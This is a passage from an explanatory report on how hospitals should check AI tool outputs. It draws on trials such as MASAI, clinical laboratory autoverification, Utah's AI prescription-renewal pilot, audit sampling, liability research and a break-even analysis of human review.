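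Evidence from everyday drafting is harder to interpret. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians answering 919 messages. The clinicians used the AI's draft as a template in 58% of cases. The pilots covered in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use of such drafts, which tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. We can't tell from either finding whether the unused drafts were good or bad, or whether the used drafts contained mistakes that clinicians missed.

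Clinicians find many errors when they read carefully. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

### Does trust spread from one function to another?

With domain-specific trust, clinicians judge separately how far to trust the assistant on each task. In 2010, the psychologists Keller and Rice tested whether people can do this with automated aids. People with *component-specific* trust treat each aid according to its own reliability. People with *system-wide* trust treat several aids as one system and have a single level of trust for all of them. In a flight simulation, participants tracked a moving target while watching gauges, with the help of aids that were either perfect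 or imperfect. They treated a perfect aid much as they treated an unreliable one beside it, which fits system-wide trust.

On a ward, the same tendency would lead a doctor to recheck routine doses that were fine after a week of clumsy letters. It would be more dangerous if good letters made the doctor trust bad insulin advice. That seems likely enough, but the flight experiment doesn't prove it, because it found that trust fell to the level of the worse aid.

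Language models are also hard to judge because their successes and failures don't follow the pattern people expect from a person. In 2024, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing whether one question was answered correctly and then predicting whether another would be. The predictions were consistent enough for software to imitate. But when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because they wrongly expected it to succeed on some of them. A doctor who sees the assistant explain a rare kidney disease very well may assume that it can also adjust a dose for failing kidneys, because a colleague who gave that explanation almost certainly could.

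Neither experiment involved clinicians deciding about patients, and the clinical studies above don't provide the missing evidence. Each experiment pooled by Cabitza and colleagues looked at a single kind of task. The three physicians in Yan and colleagues' study judged several kinds, and preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 90% of treatment cases but only 79% of diagnostic ones. They reacted differently to different answers, but the study doesn't show whether a good treatment plan made them more lenient towards the next diagnosis.

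Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving every doctor the same insulin suggestions, varying only the quality of the letters, and recording how often the doctors open the medication chart. Until somebody does this with clinicians, a hospital should assume that trust in one function carries over to others that share its screen and tone, and should show each function's own error record beside it.

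### Deciding before the AI does

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can't use the AI's answer as their starting point. In all the experiments in *Calibrating Reliance*, clinicians answered first. They seldom abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's, but they also tended to keep incorrect ones. Because every participant answered first, the experiments can't show how much this order contributed to their reluctance to change their answers.

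*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who assessed a case before seeing the AI's assessment with physicians who saw the AI's first. Of the 70 US physicians, 43 wrote down their own assessment first and 27 saw the AI's first. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that produces its own assessment, lists where it agrees and disagrees with the physician's, and critiques each diagnosis.

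The physicians who decided first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

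This does not settle which order is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI's own answers scored close to 90%. When the AI is that good, any arrangement that makes physicians follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. With the flawed advice from the trial in Pakistan, the same arrangement might lower them. Even in this study, consulting the AI sometimes lowered scores. Among physicians who decided first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

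Physicians took only slightly longer when they went first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, and the difference could be due to chance. Without six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. But these were long diagnostic puzzles, in which the physician has to think hard in either order. Deciding first adds far more time when an output is slow to produce but quick to accept, because the clinician does the whole job herself before she sees the tool's version.

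Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians went first and typed their assessment into the same conversation, the AI anchored on it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, against 3% when the AI had gone first. A physician who saw her own list come back would take it as confirmation, even though the AI was partly repeating what she had typed.

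Software can prevent this by showing the AI only the case until it has given its recommendation. The doctor using the hospital assistant could enter her insulin dose in a field that the assistant can't read, and the screen would then show both doses. In the time-budget example, she already has more than three minutes for each insulin or anticoagulant dose, which is probably enough to work one out. If she also had to work out her own answer first for 120 letters, there would be no reason to have the assistant.

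### Pictures to compare

Radiologists have an easier way to check a diagnosis: they can compare the X-ray with images from other patients who had the same disease. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) built software for this comparison. When the AI identifies a disease on a chest X-ray, the software shows four images in which physicians have confirmed that disease. If the new X-ray looks nothing like them, the AI may be wrong.

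They tested it online with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a heat map of the regions that influenced it, and the diagnosis with the four comparison images. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

| What the physician saw | Physician accuracy when the AI was right | Physician accuracy when the AI was wrong |
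|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images gave the best results when the AI was right, but these were only five points better than with the diagnosis alone, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The images made no difference when the AI was wrong, which is disappointing because the method is mainly meant to catch wrong diagnoses.

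The difficulty of the X-rays may partly explain this result. Physicians working without AI got only 24% of the second group right, so bad advice could change few correct answers to wrong ones. The software is also limited because it retrieves examples only of the disease that the AI named. A physician who notices a mismatch learns that the answer is probably wrong but gets no help in finding the right one. Adding images of the most likely alternative might help, but physicians would have more to look at.

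Solomon and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but not time. Looking at four extra images per case would add a lot of time for a radiologist with a hundred ordinary X-rays to read, though little for one with a single puzzling X-ray. The researchers found particular improvements among radiologists who were unsure of their diagnosis, so it may make sense to offer the images on request.

### Explanations that shorten the check

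An explanation can persuade a clinician to accept a recommendation or help her verify it. A survey by Fok and Weld, cited by Solomon and colleagues, found that in most applications explanations do not make people and AI together perform better than either alone, unless the explanations help people verify the answer. In the checking rule, an explanation that helps the clinician verify lowers *c*, the burden of a check, while *d*, the chance of catching an error, stays high. One that only persuades her makes her feel that she has checked when *d* is close to zero.

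A case in Yan and colleagues' paper shows what a useful explanation looks like. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma arrives with a racing heart. The model without tools identifies the rhythm and recommends adenosine, the standard first treatment. Its reasoning sounds plausible at every step but omits the asthma, which makes adenosine dangerous for her. The tool-using model also starts with adenosine, but then takes the asthma into account, searches for guidance, cites a cardiology guideline and switches to verapamil. A doctor can check this answer in under a minute by confirming the asthma in the chart and opening the cited guideline. With the first answer, the doctor would discover the problem only by reading the patient's history.

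When physicians in that study preferred the tool-using model's reasoning, the main reason in 45% of cases was that it cited literature or guidelines. This preference has a drawback, because a citation reassures people whether or not they open it. But the physicians did catch some misused sources. Of the 50 explanations they rejected, 15 misapplied evidence that the model had found.

Long explanations also take time to read. A doctor who needs four minutes to follow the reasoning behind a routine dose would do better to work out the dose themselves. The most common reason for rejection, in 21 of the 50, was that the model kept searching and criticising itself without making progress.

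The format of an explanation may also influence how often people follow bad advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, describes radiologists who used a language model's advice in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors are used to thinking, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. One possible reason is that a radiologist can check a step such as "the lesion has a smooth edge" against the image, whereas a list looks thorough but contains no such claim to test.

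### Coloured warnings

The aids described so far make a check better or easier once the clinician has decided to do one, while a warning light is meant to help her decide whether to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up their earlier trial by testing two cues shown together. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and the second was a confidence score and a traffic light for the particular case.

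According to the trial's registry entry, three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI.

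In a study reported by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone. The benefit is probably real, though it could be quite small.

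No group saw only one of the cues, so the trial can't separate their effects.

 

The accuracy figure described ChatGPT's performance on test sets, but half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so any figure above 50% overstated how reliable the advice was. A hospital that copies the idea should show the tool's error rate for the specific task, measured on its own patients.

The errors that the researchers planted in the recommendations may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice, because other models can probably spot a mistake that doesn't fit the case. But similar models may share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then all three raters could score it highly. One of the three was GPT-5.1, the model that had written the recommendations. A false green light would appear when the physician most needed a warning, and a false red one could push her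 to abandon a correct diagnosis. The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from them how often either happened.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which reviews the clinician's record during the visit and grades its warnings by severity. The tool runs on a model from OpenAI. Green means it found no concern, yellow marks a concern the clinician may choose to open, and red marks one serious enough that she has to look at it. In the checking rule's terms, Penda's colours depend largely on *L*, the harm an error would do, whereas the light in Qazi and colleagues' trial estimates *p*, the chance of an error.

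Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics in 2025. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent physicians who rated the visits. The grading also limits how much time the tool takes, because only a red warning interrupts the clinician. A false red still wastes part of a consultation, and after a false green she may assume that somebody has already checked. OpenAI took part in the study, which counted errors, not patients harmed. The later cluster-randomised trial, which assigns clinicians or clinics in groups by chance, is therefore a stronger test.

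A red light can also be much less reliable on a ward than in a trial, because errors are much rarer on a ward. Suppose a light turns red for 75% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones (both figures are invented). In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 88% of red lights mark real errors, and physicians quickly learn to respect them. If the hospital assistant gets 2% of its doses wrong, 1,000 doses include 20 errors. The light turns red for 15 of these and for 98 correct doses, so only 13% of red lights mark real errors. Staff who see six or seven false alarms for each real one may well stop looking at the light.

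Of the 887 doses without a red light, five are wrong, an error rate of about 0.6%, down from 2%. In the earlier example, checking an insulin or anticoagulant dose was worthwhile if the error rate was above 0.4%, so the doctor should keep checking those doses whatever the colour of the light. For a routine dose the threshold was 1.5%, so she could check only those with a red light, which would save her about 53 of the 60 routine checks a day, or about 49 of her 120 minutes.

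She can take those minutes only if the light catches three errors in four. If it missed every error that the assistant made by itself, slightly more than 2% of the doses without a red light would be wrong, and she would have stopped checking them. The hospital therefore has to test the light on the assistant's own mistakes from past cases before anyone relies on it to skip a check.

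## How can a hospital set the level of checking in advance?

A hospital can test an AI tool's warnings on hundreds of past cases, which one doctor can't do. It can also decide in advance which outputs staff must check in full and which they may use unchecked. Breast screening programmes and clinical laboratories have tried such rules, and the US state of Utah is trying one for prescription renewals.

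### Why a rule can beat case-by-case judgement

Clinicians who decide case by case whether to check an AI recommendation usually decide after reading it, when a fluent answer has already made a check seem unnecessary. They are also most likely to skip the check when they are busiest. If the hospital requires somebody to compare every insulin dose with the medication chart, the check doesn't depend on whether the clinician doubts the recommendation.

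A hospital can also learn the error rate much faster than one doctor can. A doctor who receives 20 insulin or anticoagulant suggestions a day would take 50 working days to see 1,000 of them, but ten such doctors who pool their checks would take five days.

A written rule makes checking depend less on who is on duty, and it makes investigations fairer. Moray and Inagaki would measure a doctor against the best strategy. The rule is a rough version of that strategy, so an investigator can compare what the doctor did with what the hospital asked her to do.

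The main objection is that the people who write a rule can't foresee every patient. A rule that common antibiotic doses need no check is wrong for someone whose kidneys have just failed. The rule should therefore set a minimum, and staff can check more whenever a case looks odd. Rules can also lead staff to comply mechanically, because a hospital can require a doctor to open the chart but can't make her think about what it shows.

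### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which mammograms need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score.

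| Risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Human readers | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | 70% | One | Score only |
| 8 to 9 (intermediate) | 20% | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | 10% | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |

The researchers also told radiologists to recall a woman for more tests if her mammogram scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false. Radiologists read each image before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start, so the view they formed was not entirely independent. The software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, which then got the standard double reading.

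| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, nearly all because the rule assigned one reader to nine in ten mammograms and two readers to the rest. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

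The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The interval cancer rate was the trial's main outcome because it reflects what the readers missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of standard double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

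The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers in that time. Some would have been found at the next screen, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. Detecting any of them raises the measured sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

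MASAI is still the best evidence that a hospital can safely match human checking to an AI's risk score. But the trial both removed most second readers and gave the remaining reader the AI's marks, so a hospital that copied only the first change could not rely on its results. Every mammogram in the trial still had at least one human reader, all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening.

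### Results that nobody looks at: clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories go further, and let software release many blood results before any member of the laboratory staff has looked at them. This is called autoverification. It usually relies on fixed rules and not on machine learning. The software applies the rules to each result, releases those that pass them all, and holds the rest for a member of staff. Typical rules cover:

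- *The instrument.* The analyser has reported no fault, and its latest quality-control samples gave the expected values.
- *The sample.* It is fit to test. Burst red cells, for example, leak potassium and make the patient's level look dangerously high.
- *The range.* The value lies between limits that the laboratory has chosen.
- *The change from the previous result.* Laboratories call this a delta check. A large jump since yesterday may mean that the patient is much sicker, or that the blood belongs to someone else.
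- *Consistency.* The result fits the others from the same tube. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so it can't exceed the total protein.

The delta check, which compares a patient's result with their previous one, deserves the most attention from anyone writing rules for AI. If a nurse swaps two patients' tubes, both potassium results may be normal, and a range rule will release them. A delta check can expose the swap because today's mistake does not affect the earlier result. This makes it an independent check, and it takes no staff time. However, it cannot be used for a new patient, who has no earlier result, and it can miss a swap between two patients with similar results.

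Release rates vary widely between laboratories because they run different tests and choose different limits. *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes a laboratory that raised its rate from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years by refining its rules. This reduced the number of results its staff checked from 6,000 to 50 in every 10,000. A rate that high is unusual, and a hospital starting out should expect a much lower one.

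Some of the hospital assistant's outputs would suit rules like these. The software could release a common antibiotic dose if a recent test shows normal kidney function, the dose is within the range in a standard reference, and the patient's chart shows no allergy or interacting drug. It would hold every other dose for the doctor to check. Letters are harder to check by rule because a paragraph has no normal range, but the software could hold any letter that names a drug missing from the patient's chart.

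Rules catch only the errors someone thought of. For example, a normal dose of the wrong antibiotic would pass every range check. The hospital therefore needs to collect the assistant's actual mistakes before writing the rules, and then count how many of those mistakes the rules would have caught.

### An initial batch: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah began with much less experience. In January 2026 it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state can waive some of its rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. The AI questions the patient, looks at a record of drugs dispensed by pharmacies, and either proposes a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*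 (2026), the list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The plan has three phases, and a physician reviews every renewal in the first. Published accounts disagree about when that phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), both relying on Politico, report that it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Healthesystems, which refers to the wording of the contract, reports that it covers the first 250 patients in total. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would still review every decision, but only after it was made. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives 250 patients. HLTH (2026) describes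 250 refills, then checks on 10% of cases, then random audits. The figure of 250 patients seems the most likely, since it comes from the account closest to the contract.

If 250 renewals in one drug class contained no errors, the rule of three would rule out an error rate above about 1.2% for that class. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average fewer than two per drug, which is almost no evidence about any but the most common drugs.

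Doctronic also told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That figure is for a different task, and the company reviewed the cases itself.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results from the first five months. The AI proposed a renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI had passed to them did not need a physician.

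So if nobody had reviewed the renewals beforehand, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician would have held back. These renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

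The 91% may also overstate the AI's performance. Physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so any gaps could mislead both. The memorandum acknowledges that a dispensing record may not show recent blood results, a new diagnosis, or a drug that a specialist has stopped. It nevertheless recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or take a free video appointment, partly because a physician already reviews every renewal. That will no longer be true after the first phase, when the missing information will matter most.

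The memorandum is more convincing on individual drugs. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. The AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill of the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which also raises the risk of bleeding. Any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. The patient would also see a physician at about 90 days and have up-to-date blood results on file. These proposals match the level of checking to the risk, but they also suggest that the original list was less cautious than the state had claimed.

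The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the whole arrangement in an April 2026 letter, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asking for a suspension. The state refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every refill. They still were in mid-July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By then, the pilot had therefore produced no evidence about how renewals go without prior review.

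Utah has repeated the design. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots the state announced in October. In one, a company called August AI will handle refills. Prescribers will at first review the refills before they are issued, and in later phases only afterwards.

### When to lighten checking and when to restore it

Utah's phases are an example of staged autonomy, in which a system gains freedom to act as evidence about it builds up. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels. The system at first only watches and raises alerts. It then makes recommendations that a human reviews, and finally it acts by itself within narrow limits and under continued supervision. The American Medical Association published a non-binding framework with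 a similar principle in October 2026. Under it, clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", and review should be stricter where failure would do more harm, as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

A hospital could turn the idea into a scheme like this one, which it would apply to each task separately.

| Stage | What staff check | What moves the task to the next stage |
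|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Every output, but nobody acts on them | Good results on the hospital's own patients |
| Full checking | Every output, before use | Enough independent checks to show that errors are rarer than the rate at which checking pays |
| Selective checking | Outputs that a rule holds, plus a random sample of the rest | A long run of good audits, including enough unusual patients |
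| Spot audit | A random sample, after use | None; the audits continue |

In the earlier invented example, the hospital could end full checking of letters after about 30 checks without an error, but it would need about 1,000 for insulin and anticoagulant doses. The same assistant can therefore be at different stages for different tasks. It may never get past full checking for insulin, because if it gets 2% of those doses wrong, it will make about 20 errors in 1,000 doses.

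A hospital that allows no errors in its test may reject a tool that is good enough. Suppose that 2% of the letters contain an error and the checker notices four out of five of these errors. More than a third of the time, she will find at least one error in 30 letters and the assistant will fail. If the hospital instead checked 100 letters and allowed up to five errors, the assistant would almost always pass, and the result would support about the same conclusion.

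The hospital should also write down what returns a task to full checking:

- *A software update.* The count of checks starts again for every task that the update could affect. To shorten the wait, the hospital can keep a few hundred past cases with known answers and run the new version on them first. It also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes. TechTarget reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that suppliers may make significant changes to a tool, once hospitals have accepted it, without the same scrutiny.
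- *A new patient group.* If a ward starts taking dialysis patients, their doses need full checking, but everyone else's can stay as they were.
- *An error.* One clumsy letter in a hundred is what the hospital expected. A wrong insulin dose that passed the rules is more serious, and staff should check every similar dose until someone knows why it happened.

It is better to agree on these triggers in advance, because a department used to lighter checking will find reasons to keep it. The hospital also has to keep enough staff to return to heavier checking. If the software in MASAI had failed for a month, the radiologists would have had about 80% more readings to do. A screening service that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload could not have managed that.

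### How much a spot audit can detect

In a spot audit, someone fully checks a random sample of outputs that staff otherwise use unchecked. If the tool's error rate is *p* and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one in *n* outputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of letters contain an error, an audit of 100 letters has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least one. If the error rate is 0.5%, the chance is only 39%, so the audit will usually miss a problem that affects one letter in 200. Missing a problem that rare may not matter for letters, but it would for insulin doses.

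| True error rate | Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding an error in 100 outputs | In 300 | In 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 87% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | Half | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | All | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.5% | Half | 22% | 53% | 78% |

The hospital can add letters with deliberate mistakes to the audit pile to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted mistakes, she probably misses about three in ten real errors. Somebody must make sure the altered letters never reach a patient.

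One error is weak evidence of a problem if the hospital already expects 2% of letters to contain one, so the hospital needs to set the number of errors that will prompt action. Suppose it audits 100 letters a month and restores full checking if six or more contain an error. If the error rate stays at 2%, an audit will reach six by chance about once every five years. If the rate jumps to 10%, the next audit has a 94% chance of detecting the increase. If it rises only to 5%, the chance is 38% a month, so the hospital would probably notice within two or three months.

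At three minutes a letter, this audit takes five hours a month. The doctor has two hours a day for checking, so someone else should do the audit. She sends about 2,400 letters in 20 working days, of which about 48 contain an error, and the audit finds two of them. An audit is therefore useful for detecting when the tool has become worse, but does very little for the patients whose letters have already gone out.

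With a purely random sample, reviewers also spend most of their effort on harmless letters. If one letter in ten mentions a change of medication, a sample of 100 will contain about ten such letters. The hospital would do better to draw 50 from the letters that mention a change and 50 from the rest, and report the two error rates separately.

### How far the law lets a hospital reduce checks

Since 2016, US federal law has not counted decision-support software as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must let healthcare professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions.

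The test concerns how the supplier designs and describes the product, and does not require doctors to check each dose. But if a dosing tool is exempt because doctors can review its reasoning, a hospital that lets them use its doses without that review is relying on the tool in a way the exemption did not intend, and the FDA has never assessed the tool. The hospital should at least ask the supplier whether the intended use includes unchecked doses. Utah's programme has not clarified the federal position, because the FDA declined to comment on the programme and said it fell outside the agency's purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

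In the European Union, the AI Act will require hospitals to assign human oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes what this means for hospitals and gives a deadline of August 2026, which the EU has since postponed (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product already regulated under other EU laws, such as a medical device.

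The Act calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to check every output, which leaves room for tiers and audits. The duty to use the system according to its instructions, which Dennstädt and colleagues also list, may limit the hospital more. If the instructions require a clinician to confirm each finding, the hospital can't check a monthly sample instead.

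Utah may soon adopt a stricter definition of review than either of these. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law that the state published in November 2026. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an output go ahead unless someone stops it would not count. A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a special agreement with the state, like Doctronic's.

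Under the same draft, a review also doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A doctor who spent 36 seconds on each of 200 outputs might therefore not have reviewed any of them in the legal sense. This provision is sensible because it stops a hospital from meeting its obligations with only a signature. But it also means a hospital can't satisfy the draft just by telling staff to check everything.

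### Who answers for an error that nobody checked

The evidence on liability comes largely from experiments with mock jurors. *Nonalgorithmic* describes one in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued by the patient.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

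A clinician who rejects a correct warning therefore seems to face more legal risk than one who never received a warning, which gives her a reason to accept doubtful ones. Disclosing the false-alarm rate removed that effect. A hospital that measures and records its tools' error rates may be able to protect staff who had good grounds to disagree with a tool.

Reading the scan independently before seeing the AI's result may help the clinician in court as well as the patient. In a later experiment, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand.

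The participants read short descriptions, while real jurors hear evidence from both sides. The results also concern radiologists who missed something that the AI had found. They provide little evidence about cases where a doctor sends an unchecked letter or accepts a wrong dose, which is the situation a lighter checking rule creates.

Under Utah's draft, a clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, including for how they chose, configured and monitored the system.

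If the draft becomes law, a hospital that lets doctors send letters without reading them will itself have to defend that rule, and its audit records will be the obvious evidence. A rule that staff have no time to follow could be worse than a lenient one, because the patient's lawyer could use the rule against the doctor who skipped the check and the staffing figures against the hospital that made the check impossible.

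## When does human checking make decisions worse?

A clinician who checks an AI tool's outputs may replace a correct output with a wrong decision, a risk that hospitals usually overlook when they require checks. As the tool improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change, so at some point her checks may make the final decisions less accurate than the tool's outputs.

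### The break-even point

Suppose a checker corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 2,000 outputs from each of two tools. All the numbers are invented.

| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 of 400 | 80 of 1,600 | 84% |
| 95% | 40 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 92.25% |

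She is equally careful with both tools, but she improves the first and makes the second worse. If the AI's error rate is *p*, she corrects a share *d* of its errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs, the final accuracy is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* · *d*

Checking breaks even when the errors she corrects equal the ones she adds, so that *p* · *d* = (1 − *p*) · *f*. Solving for *p* gives

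*p* = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Here that is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%, so checking lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time. This is the earlier checking rule for a check that takes no time and errors that all do the same harm, except that *d* now counts the errors she corrects, because noticing an error doesn't help accuracy if she replaces it with a different one.

A hospital can find out whether checking raises accuracy without measuring *d* or *f*. Someone who doesn't know which version came from the AI can review the outputs that staff changed and decide which version was right. Checking raises accuracy if corrections outnumber wrong overrides. With the 80% tool, 160 of the checker's 240 changes are corrections, but with the 95% tool only 40 of 135 are.

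A check that lowers accuracy can still protect patients, because accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose 10 of the better tool's 100 errors do 100 units of harm each and the other 90 do 1 unit each, for a total of 1,090 units. If the checker's 40 corrections include 8 of the dangerous errors, and each of her 95 wrong overrides does 1 unit of harm, the total falls to 353 units.

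That result depends on her wrong overrides being minor. If just 8 of the 95 had been as dangerous as the worst AI errors, the total would have risen to 1,145 units, and the hospital would have done better not to check. The reviewer should therefore grade each changed output by the harm it could do.

### The argument for taking physicians out

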